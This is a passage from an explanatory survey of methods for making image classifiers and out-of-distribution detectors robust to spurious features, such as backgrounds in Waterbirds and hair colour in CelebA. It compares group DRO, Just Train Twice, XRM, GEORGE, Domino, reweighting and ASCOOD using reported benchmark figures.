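Le and colleagues also tested a network that classifies skin images as benign or malignant. About 46% of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant image does. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto some malignant validation and test images. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant images without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign images without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. They define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. By the usual definition, which takes the group with the lowest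 accuracy after retraining, worst-group accuracy was 77.7%.

The patch may not have caused the original errors. Before retraining, the network recognised malignant images about equally often with a patch (65.0%) and without one (64.4%). Only 12% of the training images were malignant, which may better explain the low accuracy. After retraining, the network recognised 98.6% of the malignant images with a pasted patch, 13 points more than without one. Perhaps the new last layer learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of cancer, since no benign image had one. If so, the balanced data introduced a new spurious feature.

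Heat maps of individual neurons also suggested that some reliance on the patches remained. Some of the neurons that the new last layer used responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but responded to the patch instead when one was present. Le and colleagues caution that such heat maps may be inaccurate.

### Someone has to know the groups

Group DRO, group reweighting and subsampling all need a group label for every training image. Last-layer retraining needs labels only for the small balanced set, but someone still has to know which spurious feature to balance. Imperfect group labels can still help. Sagawa and colleagues trained a group DRO model on CelebA with 64 groups, defined using "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the model had the correct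 groups and 37.8% for standard training.

Group labels matter even more for choosing the settings than for training. Idrissi and colleagues also chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. This lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, from 80.5% to 65.6%. Standard training tuned with group labels reached 73.5%, so the labels helped more when used to tune standard training than when used only to train group DRO.

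Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the training images that a first model gets wrong. It uses no group labels in training, but its accuracy can still depend on having them for tuning. Luo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% when group labels are used for tuning. Without those labels, they list 40.6%, below their result for standard training.

### Repairing one shortcut can strengthen another

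A dataset can have several spurious features, or shortcuts, and the person who defines the groups may know about only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this with UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and an object beside the car usually match the type of car. They compared accuracy on the usual mix of images with accuracy when the background, the object or both were unusual. On both UrbanCars and ImageNet, reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. Class imbalance cannot explain the UrbanCars result, because the dataset has equal numbers of urban and country cars.

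Balancing only the background is not enough, as the earlier example of adding up evidence shows. Suppose the car contributes a log-odds of 2 and the object 2.94. With a balanced background, an urban car beside a country object has a log-odds of 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, so the classifier still labels it a country car.

Gradient starvation could explain why reliance on the object would increase, since a background that no longer predicts the label cannot slow the learning of the object. An experiment with transformers, a common type of neural network, suggests that shortcuts compete in a similar way. In *MiMu* (2025), models trained with only a background shortcut did worst, models trained with only a watermark did best, and models trained with both were in between. The paper attributes this middle result to less reliance on the background.

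Balancing the training data across every shortcut quickly becomes impractical as the number of shortcuts grows. In UrbanCars, two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two objects make eight groups. One group has only 10 training images, so subsampling all eight to equal size would leave at most 80 of roughly 8,000 images. Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble to reduce a model's reliance on several shortcuts without increasing its reliance on others.

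### Worst-group accuracy in 2026

Luo and colleagues compare their method, SAGE, with older ones and sort the methods by the group labels they use. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for some of them.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 73.2 | 44.6 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| SAGE | None | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 |
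| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation set, for tuning | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Decompose and Compose | Validation set, for tuning | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for training and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 89.9 | 88.9 |

Last-layer retraining (2022) still has the best result in this comparison on Waterbirds, and group DRO (2019) has the best on CelebA. SAGE comes within about three points of both without any group labels. It infers likely groups from the images, generates extra pictures for the rare groups and retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated pictures. It still needs outside information, because it uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a large collection of other pictures.

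Two other methods from 2026 also replace group labels with another source of information. Zhao, He and colleagues infer the spurious feature with an image-generating model, then apply group DRO (*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, 2026). They report the highest worst-group accuracy among methods without group labels, while training at most 0.22% of the model's parameters. Kim and colleagues use unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used. A wildlife survey, for example, could collect such images before anyone had identified the birds in them.

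Small differences between the best methods mean little, especially on CelebA. Its test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, the gap between 88.3% and 88.9% is about one photograph.

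## Can the minority groups be found when nobody has labelled them?

Several methods find the minority groups well enough to train a more robust classifier, although the groups they find include many images that don't belong. Some methods select training images that a classifier gets wrong, and others cluster images by a network's internal representation of them. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice raises worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, even though only a fifth of the images it selects are waterbirds on land. Most of these methods work poorly without group labels for choosing their settings, and none can find a group that is missing from the data.

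### Just Train Twice

A network that has trained only briefly tends to get the majority groups right and the minority groups wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, build a method with two stages on this observation:

1. Train a network in the standard way for T passes over the data, then collect the training images it misclassifies in an error set E.
2. Train a new network on all the images, but count each image in E λ times.

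The second network minimises

λ · Σ loss(images in E) + Σ loss(all other images)

The best settings for Waterbirds were T = 60 and λ = 100. Suppose one training image shows a pelican in a bamboo forest, and after 60 passes the first network still classifies it as a landbird because of the bamboo. The image is labelled "waterbird", so it goes into E and appears 100 times in every pass of the second network's training. Its share of the total weight rises only about 16-fold, because all 260 or so images in E gain weight. If the first network had classified the pelican correctly, the image's share would have fallen to about a sixth of what it was.

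Liu and colleagues then used the true group labels to check what E contained. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of E. The table gives approximate numbers for all four groups, calculated from the shares they report.

| Group | Training images | Images in E | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
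| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

More than half of E consists of waterbirds on water, which belong to a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare overall. When they removed these images from E, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

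The weights may explain this. Before the second stage, waterbirds have 2% of the weight among land images and 85% among water images, so the background is a strong clue to the class. Afterwards they have 56% and 67%, so the background is only a weak clue. If E contained no waterbirds on water, waterbirds would have only 13% of the weight among water images, and water would become evidence for "landbird".

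The number of images in E from each group matters much more than which images they are. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in E with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

The method also helped on the other three datasets they tried. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, Just Train Twice |
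|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 88.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 78.6 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 |

Keeping E fixed seems important. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it during the second stage on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes, 72.1% with one every 20, and 88.6% with one every 50.

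### Environment inference

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) also starts from a trained network, called the reference model. The method keeps this model fixed and divides the training images into two environments in which its outputs relate differently to the correct labels. If the model relies on the background, the same output should usually be right in one environment and wrong in the other.

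Let qᵢ(e) be the probability that image i belongs to environment e, and let f(xᵢ) be the reference model's logits. The method looks at the loss

R(e) = (1/n) · Σ qᵢ(e) · loss(w · f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where w is a number that multiplies all the logits and starts at 1. The slope of R(e) with respect to w is zero if neither larger nor smaller logits would improve the fit in that environment. The algorithm adjusts the probabilities qᵢ to make the slopes as steep as possible.

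For the classifier that uses only the background, with 95% confidence, each image it gets right contributes −0.147 to the slope and each image it gets wrong contributes +2.80. It gets 95% of the images right, so the contributions cancel and a random split gives a slope of zero in both environments. Splitting the images into waterbirds and landbirds also gives zero if the classes are equally common. Separating the images it gets right from those it gets wrong gives −0.14 and +0.14, and puts both minority groups in the same environment.

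Creager and colleagues prove that, when the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the most informative split separates images where this feature agrees with the label from those where it disagrees. A second network then trains on the inferred environments, for example with group DRO. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. Most of the minority images ended up in one environment, although Creager and colleagues show this only in a chart. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% using the true groups.

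Creager and colleagues also altered a set of census records so that race and sex helped to predict income in training, but the correlations were reversed in the test data. Standard training reached 31.1% accuracy on the test data, while environment inference reached 78.8%. Environment inference also produced better-calibrated probabilities on the test data than a competing method that gives more weight to hard examples.

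### Twin networks that copy each other's mistakes

A standard network gets most of the waterbirds on land right, so its errors reveal only part of the minority. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, deliberately make the networks worse. Their method, XRM (cross-risk minimisation), has four steps:

1. Split the training images at random into two halves and train one network on each half.
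2. During training, let each network classify the images in the other network's half. If it is confident that an image belongs to a class other than its label, change the label to that class with a probability that grows with the confidence.
3. Continue training both networks on the changed labels.
4. At the end, go back to the original labels. Put an image in the "mistake" environment if at least one network gets it wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right.

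With two classes and confidence p, the probability of changing a label is 2p − 1. Suppose the pelican in the forest is in the first network's half, and the second network classifies it as a landbird with 95% confidence. The label changes to "landbird" with a probability of 90%, and the first network then learns to associate bamboo with "landbird" in this image too. At 60% confidence, the probability would be only 20%. The lower probability protects the labels early in training, when the predictions are still guesses. Each network strengthens the other's reliance on the spurious feature, an effect Pezeshki and colleagues call an "echo chamber".

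Each class has two environments, which makes four groups. On Waterbirds, the "mistake" environment contained most of both minority groups and no landbirds on land. Pezeshki and colleagues then trained classifiers with group DRO on three kinds of groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Standard training | Classes as groups | Human groups | XRM groups |
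|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |

The inferred groups work about as well as the human-labelled ones. The second column shows that part of the improvement on CelebA comes from treating "blond" and "not blond" as the two groups, without finding any hidden groups. This adds 14 points because blond people are rare. On Waterbirds, the same step adds less than a point.

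The results depend on how the engineer uses the groups. When Pezeshki and colleagues subsampled the data instead of using group DRO, the XRM groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for the human-labelled groups. On CivilComments, the XRM groups gave 44.6%, far below the result of standard training. Errors in the sizes of the inferred groups may harm subsampling more than group DRO.

Inferred groups can be useful without matching the ones people would choose. PACS is a dataset of objects shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When Pezeshki and colleagues held out the photographs for testing, the groups XRM inferred partly matched the styles for houses but not at all for dogs. Across the dataset's four tests, CORAL, another robust training method, reached 77.3% accuracy in its worst style with XRM's groups, compared with 77.7% with the human ones and 71.6% with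 random ones.

### Clusters in the network's features

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in the model's internal representation instead of in its errors.

1. Train a network in the standard way and take each image's features from the layer before the logits.
2. Compress the features to a few dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
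3. Cluster each class separately. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are, then splits them further to catch small clusters that it missed.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that a group with unusually low accuracy must be at least partly separable in the features that the model's last layer receives. If waterbirds on land had exactly the same features as waterbirds on water, the last layer would make the same predictions for both, with equal accuracy. But partial separation does not guarantee that a clustering algorithm will find the right boundary.

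In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster contained about 90% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 19% of the cluster, and the rest were waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, the best cluster for blond men contained 88% of them, but six out of seven people in the cluster were women. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40.3% to only 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true groups.

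The choice of features explains much of the CelebA result. Sohoni and colleagues repeated the clustering with features from BiT, the pretrained network that also did well in the SPROD benchmark. Blond men then made up 93% of the best cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, BiT features did worse than features from the network trained on the task. An engineer without group labels cannot reliably know in advance which features will work, and Sohoni and colleagues leave this choice as an open problem.

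Engineers can also use clusters to detect a problem without retraining the network. The standard Waterbirds network had an accuracy of 97.3% overall but 76.8% in the worst cluster. The cluster figure understated the problem, because accuracy in the true worst group was 63.3%.

On skin images, where many of the benign examples again had a coloured patch, clustering found a group that the researchers had not looked for. In 70% of the runs, it split the benign images without a patch further, and one of the resulting clusters consisted mostly of lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The network did worst on these lesions, and GEORGE's second training stage did not noticeably improve its performance on them. Finding a weak group therefore does not ensure that retraining will fix it, because some groups are harder to classify.

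### Can the groups be named automatically?

Someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster or an error set have in common. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, XRM separated planes against blue skies and deer in green landscapes from less typical pictures. Pezeshki and colleagues looked at examples and recognised background colour as the spurious feature.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates this step with networks trained on images and text together. Such a network places a picture and a matching phrase close to each other in the same feature space. Domino computes these features for every image, then uses a mixture model to group the images into overlapping clusters based on their features, their true labels and the classifier's predictions. Images therefore tend to share a cluster if they look alike and the classifier makes the same mistake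 on them. Domino then uses the text side of the network to find a phrase for each cluster.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, a method for finding unlabelled groups, in 1,235 settings, each combining a dataset, a classifier and a known weak group, or "slice". The datasets included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare kinds of example, some broke a correlation and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of the settings.

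These figures mean that an engineer has to check the names against the images, although an inexact name can still be useful. In a wildlife survey, for example, "forest" would be almost as informative as "land". The test also measures only the ten images that best fit a discovered slice. Ten clear examples are enough to recognise a problem, but retraining would require most of the group, and the test does not show that Domino has found that many. Domino only describes the slice, so the engineer still has to repair the model.

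A correct name for a group is also not enough to determine whether the feature it describes is spurious. "Bird in a forest" and "young gull with brown feathers" might both describe waterbirds that a classifier often gets wrong, but only the forest is irrelevant to the class. Someone who knows about birds has to make that distinction.

SAGE, the 2026 method built on an image generator, also draws on outside knowledge. Its worst-group accuracy is close to XRM's on Waterbirds and lower on CelebA, but the experimental setups differed, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

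### A network that makes no errors reveals no groups

Methods that rely on training errors only work if the network still makes some. Creager and colleagues trained a standard network on Waterbirds that classified 100% of its training images correctly, so there would have been no errors to use. They found that environment inference worked better with a reference model that had not finished training, probably because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

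Stopping too soon causes the opposite problem, because the network then makes errors on all kinds of images. Just Train Twice worked well on Waterbirds when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worse outside this range. Pezeshki and colleagues found that earlier approaches of this kind reached 79% worst-group accuracy with exactly the right stopping point but 68% without it. XRM avoids the problem by counting mistakes on images that one of its networks did not train on and so cannot have memorised.

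### Choosing the settings without group labels

Engineers usually choose the stopping point by trying several and comparing worst-group accuracy on validation images. That comparison requires group labels, which these methods are supposed to make unnecessary. Pezeshki and colleagues collected published results with and without those labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without labels | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without labels |
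|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 66.4 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| Environment inference | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |
| XRM | – | 88.1 | – | 89.1 |

Without group labels, environment inference does worse than standard training on both datasets, and Just Train Twice does worse on CelebA. Liu and colleagues, who developed Just Train Twice, got even lower results when they tuned it for average accuracy, including 62.5% on Waterbirds.

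XRM needs no group labels to choose its settings, because it counts the labels that have changed by the end of training. More changes indicate that the networks rely more heavily on the spurious feature, and on Waterbirds this count closely tracked the final worst-group accuracy. GEORGE also avoids group labels by using accuracy in the worst cluster to decide which version of the network to keep.

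A small number of labels may be enough. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it with only 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. *Spread Spurious Attribute*, described in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), instead uses a small labelled set to train a network that predicts the groups, then applies group DRO to the predicted groups.

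A wildlife survey could also combine automatic discovery with human checks. The error set of Just Train Twice contains about 5% of the Waterbirds training images. A biologist who looked only at those would find 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and would notice the pattern without knowing about it beforehand, but would find only 69 of the 184 landbirds on water.

### Wrong labels look like minority examples

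An error-based method cannot distinguish a photograph of a sparrow in a forest mislabelled "waterbird" from a correctly labelled photograph of a pelican in a forest, because in both cases the network confidently predicts "landbird" and the label is "waterbird". If 1% of the landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set were mislabelled, there would be 35 such photographs, compared with the 49 real waterbirds on land in the error set. Just Train Twice would show the second network each mislabelled photograph 100 times.

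Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, a method for cleaning data, also trains two networks on separate halves of the dataset, but treats a confident mistake on an unseen image as evidence of a wrong label. It would try to correct the pelican's label, while XRM would assign the pelican to a minority group. Only someone who looks at the picture can tell which method is right. The mislabelled MultiNLI examples in the abstention experiments showed that this problem also occurs in real datasets.

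These methods can still work when some labels are wrong. Creager and colleagues tested environment inference on coloured digits after giving a random 25% of the images the wrong label, which limits any classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label more often than shape did, so the reference model learned colour and the method found useful environments. The final classifier reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 13.8% for standard training.

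The method failed when there was less than 10% noise. Shape then predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape. Its errors no longer revealed which images had unusual colours, and the second network learned to ignore shape instead of colour.

XRM has the same weakness, because it assumes that the feature its networks learn most easily is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues built a version of the coloured digits in which colour was the core feature. Standard training reached 75% accuracy on the test data, while XRM with group DRO reached only 40%. In another version, shape was the core feature and XRM did much better than standard training. The pooled training data looked the same in both versions, so no method could have worked out from those data alone which feature was core.

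### Groups that are missing from the data

If every waterbird in the training set were on water, a classifier that used only the background would make no mistakes, so the error set would be empty. XRM would not change any labels, and no cluster could contain waterbirds on land. A validation set from the same source would not help, because it would lack the group too. The survey would have to collect pictures from other places before any of these methods could work.

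The error-based methods also cannot check new photographs once the classifier is in use, because they identify a minority image by comparing a prediction with a known label. Disagreement between XRM's two networks would not reveal a new pelican in a forest, because the networks are trained to match each other's predictions, and on Waterbirds they mostly agreed even when both were wrong. A photograph of an empty lake has no correct label to compare with a prediction.

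## Can a detector be trained to ignore the spurious feature?

Training can make a detector depend less on the spurious feature, but neither of the two main methods solves the problem on every dataset. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath raised AUROC for landscapes without birds from 82.1% to 86.9% by reweighting the training images so that the background no longer predicted the label. ASCOOD, proposed in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on damaged copies of its own training images. It lowered FPR95 on such landscapes to 11.4%, but on CelebA it still accepted 42.6% of the bald men. Unlike reweighting, ASCOOD doesn't require anyone to know the spurious feature in advance, but its rationale assumes that the network's output already depends more on the object than on the background.

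### How the background gets past each kind of detector

Detectors miss an empty lake more often than a cat indoors. Neither image contains a bird, so Zhang and Ranganath infer that the difference comes from how the network uses the background. They explain the two kinds of detector separately.

For output-based detectors, let z be the value of the spurious feature, such as water or land. If z predicts the label well in training, the logits f(x) may depend on little else:

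f(x) ≈ g(z)

An image of a lake without a bird then gets nearly the same logits as an image of a waterbird on a lake, so no score computed from the logits can separate them. The logits for an indoor scene can still look unusual because the network never trained on that background. The similarity in logits between the two lake images would also explain why output-based detection gets worse as the spurious correlation gets stronger.

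Feature-based detection was also poor in their experiments, but it changed less with the correlation. They think this is because the internal representation contains the background whether or not the background predicts the label. A lake image without a bird then resembles the training images in everything except the bird. A perfect model of the training representations could still be used to detect that difference, but a real detector has to estimate this model, and estimation errors matter more when only a few dimensions show the difference.

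Background dimensions can make a detector miss the bird's absence even without estimation errors. Suppose a representation has one number for the bird and nine for the background, all independent and normally distributed. A photograph of a lake with no bird has typical background numbers, but its bird number is three standard deviations from the mean. A Mahalanobis detector that accepts 95% of bird photographs would accept about 59% of these lake photographs. If the representation contained only the bird number, the detector would reject them all.

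### Reweighting

To stop the logits from depending on the background, Zhang and Ranganath multiply the loss on each training image by

p(y) / p(y | z)

where p(y) is the share of all images with label y and p(y | z) is the share among images with the same background. Applied to the usual Waterbirds training set, the formula gives these weights:

| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
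| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

Waterbirds now have 23% of the weight on both backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label. The formula leaves the overall frequencies of the bird classes and backgrounds unchanged. On the Waterbirds dataset, the researchers also gave the two classes equal total weight. Ideally, an empty lake would then get a confidence of 50%, because the background adds nothing to the log-odds.

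Zhang and Ranganath cite a proof that a classifier fitted to the reweighted distribution has the best worst-case performance over a range of distributions that differ only in how background and label are related. The proof holds if the background can be determined from the image and the range is wide enough. But all of these distributions contain only images of birds, so the proof does not cover an image of a lake with no bird. They therefore claim only that a robust classifier is more likely to detect such inputs.

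### Removing the background from the representation

Reweighting gives the network no reason to use the background, but it does not stop the representation from containing it. For feature-based detectors, the training loss therefore includes a penalty:

reweighted loss + λ · I(z; r(x), y)

Here r(x) is the representation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mutual information I measures how much the representation and the label together reveal about the background. It is the average, over the reweighted data, of

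log [p(z | r(x), y) / p(z)]

A second network, the critic, estimates p(z | r(x), y) by predicting the background. The penalty is zero if the critic's predictions are no better than guessing from the background's overall frequency. Training takes a lot of compute because the critic needs two passes over the data after every step of the main network.

The penalty has to be computed on the reweighted data. In the original data, the kind of bird predicts the background, so the penalty would remove information about the bird from the representation.

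A simpler penalty would require only that r(x) alone reveal nothing about z, a condition called marginal independence. Zhang and Ranganath show with a one-dimensional representation why this is not enough. An input consists of two unrelated numbers, y for the bird and z for the background, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Spurious OOD inputs have the same backgrounds, but their y lies between −1 and 0. The network may keep only one number. If it keeps r = y, the two kinds of input never overlap. But it could instead keep

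r = y + z, minus 1 if the sum is above 1.

For familiar inputs, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the background, so z cannot be inferred from r alone. But a familiar input with y = 0.7 and z = 0.6 and an OOD input with y = −0.3 and z = 0.6 both have r = 0.3. Half of the OOD inputs have r between 0 and 1, the same range as the familiar ones.

The full penalty rules out this representation because r reveals the background once y is known. For example, if y is 0.7 and r is 0.3, z can only be 0.6. Marginal independence also did worse in a test on Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.9.

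### What the training achieved

The next table compares reweighting with the robust training methods that Ming and colleagues tried earlier. It gives AUROC in per cent for the energy score on Waterbirds landscapes at a correlation of 0.7, with standard errors over four runs.

| Training method | Networks trained by | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ming and colleagues | 80.98 ± 2.22 |
| Domain-adversarial (DANN) | Ming and colleagues | 81.11 ± 3.10 |
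| Risk extrapolation (REx) | Ming and colleagues | 81.25 ± 2.49 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Ming and colleagues | 81.29 ± 2.62 |
| Conditional domain-adversarial (CDANN) | Ming and colleagues | 82.13 ± 1.76 |
| Group DRO | Ming and colleagues | 82.94 ± 2.29 |
| Standard | Zhang and Ranganath | 82.14 ± 1.55 |
| Reweighting | Zhang and Ranganath | 86.86 ± 1.59 |

The five older methods gained at most two points over their own baseline, well within the noise. Reweighting gained 4.7 points, which Zhang and Ranganath call statistically significant. If the runs are independent, that gain has a standard error of 2.2 points, so with only four runs on each side the result is borderline. Reweighting beat group DRO by 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is even weaker evidence.

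The other experiments support this result. Reweighting also improved output-based detection on coloured digits and CelebA, except with the energy score on the digits. It helped on all four versions of Waterbirds that the researchers generated with different random seeds.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Zhang and Ranganath attribute it to greater robustness, which they measure by accuracy on test images with balanced backgrounds. On CelebA at a correlation of 0.9, this accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.0%. On Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, accuracy stayed at about 93% even though AUROC rose by 4.7 points. Reweighting may have changed the network's confidence on Waterbirds without changing many of its answers.

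The joint penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score. It did not help on the coloured digits, where the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. Each class therefore contained both digits, so a single class centre would lie between two clusters. On CelebA at a correlation of 0.9, the results varied too much between runs to show an improvement.

The penalty also removed only part of the background information. The researchers trained decision trees to predict the background from the representation and measured their AUROC, where 50% would mean that no usable information remained. On Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.9, the AUROC was 93% after standard training, still 93% after reweighting, and 74% with the penalty.

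An engineer has to choose the detector before training, because each kind needs the classifier to be trained differently. At the same correlation, reweighting raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on house numbers from 91.5% to 96.3%. Adding the penalty lowered it to 69.8%, although the Mahalanobis score reached 100% on the same network. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that the penalty makes the classifier harder to train.

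### Why other robust methods gained little

This is partly because each of the environments discussed earlier has only one background. IRM and REx need the strength of the correlation to differ between environments, and group DRO needs groups defined by the combination of label and background.

Zhang and Ranganath also object to some of the methods. DANN trains the representation to contain no information about the environment, here the background. At a correlation of 0.7, the kind of bird predicts the background with 70% accuracy, so DANN has to discard information about the bird. CDANN avoids this conflict by applying the requirement within each class. This requirement can still be too strict, because in some cases the best predictor that satisfies it is never better than the reweighted one and is sometimes worse.

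Even with the right groups, group DRO may be poorly suited to detection. Its objective depends only on the group with the highest loss, whereas reweighting keeps every image in the loss. If the highest group loss cannot fall, the group DRO objective does not reward higher confidence on the other groups. A detector needs high scores for all familiar images so that a threshold can separate them from unfamiliar ones.

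These arguments are plausible, but the comparison does not test them because it uses Ming and colleagues' older results and includes no group DRO model trained with the correct groups.

### Using the border of the image instead of labels

Reweighting normally needs a background label for every training image. Zhang and Ranganath tested the outer border of each image as a substitute, since the bird is usually near the centre and the border shows mostly background. A separate network learns to predict the class label y from the border alone, and its probability replaces p(y | z) in the formula.

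Suppose the classes are equally common and the border network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.1 for a bamboo border. A pelican in front of that bamboo gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a landbird there gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. On Waterbirds, detection and balanced accuracy were comparable to the results with exact background labels, at both correlation strengths and for both kinds of detector.

The method depends on the border network being well calibrated. If the network gave the pelican's label a probability of 2% instead of 10%, the weight would be 25 instead of 5. If the network memorised its training images, it would give every correct label a probability near 100%, and the pelican would get no extra weight.

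Using the border also requires knowing that the spurious feature appears at the edge of the picture. A border would not isolate gender in a portrait, and it could miss an object placed beside a car. Zhang and Ranganath suggest other substitutes, such as an image with shuffled pixels when the spurious feature lies in low-level pixel statistics.

### How ASCOOD makes its own outliers

ASCOOD needs neither background labels nor a description of the spurious feature. It creates artificial OOD images, or outliers, by trying to destroy the object in each training image while keeping the background. On Waterbirds, each training step works as follows:

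1. For every pixel value, calculate how much a small change would affect the logit of the correct class. These slopes form the gradient G = ∂f_y/∂x.
2. Keep the 10% of slopes that are largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero.
3. Add the result to the image, multiplied by a number α: x′ = x + α·G. A large α wipes out whatever those pixels showed.
4. Train the network to classify the original image x correctly and to be undecided about the damaged image x′.

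The loss for one image is

loss(x, y) + λ · KL(p(x′) ‖ uniform)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the damaged image are from being equal. With two classes, it is 0 at a confidence of 50% and 0.49 at 95%. During training, α falls from 300 to 30. The damage has to be severe at first because early gradients are unreliable. Later, milder damage produces outliers that are harder to tell from real birds.

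Adding the gradient rather than subtracting it is meant to make the outliers harder to detect. A small step along the gradient raises the logit of the correct class, so the network can score the damaged picture as more like a waterbird even as the bird disappears. In an earlier version of the same work, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, Regmi (2024) expected the same step to lower that logit. Calculus supports the later claim for small steps, but when α is large the logit could rise or fall.

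ASCOOD also standardises the features before the last layer. For each image, it subtracts the mean of the m features, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant σ. The resulting vector always has length σ√(m − 1), which is 22.6 for 512 features and σ = 1. The network therefore cannot become more confident by enlarging its features, although the last layer's weights can still grow.

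### ASCOOD's results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives FPR95 in per cent on images of landscapes and bald men. The correlation in the training data was about 0.9 for Waterbirds and 0.8 for CelebA.

| Training and score | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, softmax confidence | 60.4 | 56.0 |
| Best of 30 other methods | 31.7 | 50.4 |
| ASCOOD, softmax confidence | 24.1 | 49.6 |
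| ASCOOD, ODIN | 11.4 | 42.6 |

The main results use the ODIN score, which alters an image's pixels. The researchers chose the strength of this alteration by testing seven values on a validation set of OOD images, so ASCOOD's best detector needs outside images for tuning even though ASCOOD trains without them. With plain softmax confidence, which needs no such tuning, ASCOOD still improves on standard training by 36 points on Waterbirds but only about six on CelebA.

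Outliers without the spurious feature helped less. When the researchers used photographs of cars as outliers, FPR95 on Waterbirds was 33.3%, and on CelebA the detector accepted every bald man. SPROD, the prototype method, did well on Waterbirds without training on outliers. It reached an AUROC of 98.8% with a frozen network, compared with 97.5% for ASCOOD, although the two experiments used different networks.

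The supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* compares several ways of damaging the images. The next table shows the best FPR95 for each, in per cent. The first row comes from Regmi.

| How the outlier differs from the training image | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.2 | – |
| Shuffle pixels chosen at random | 19.5 | 52.8 |
| Shuffle the pixels with the largest gradients | 13.2 | 47.3 |
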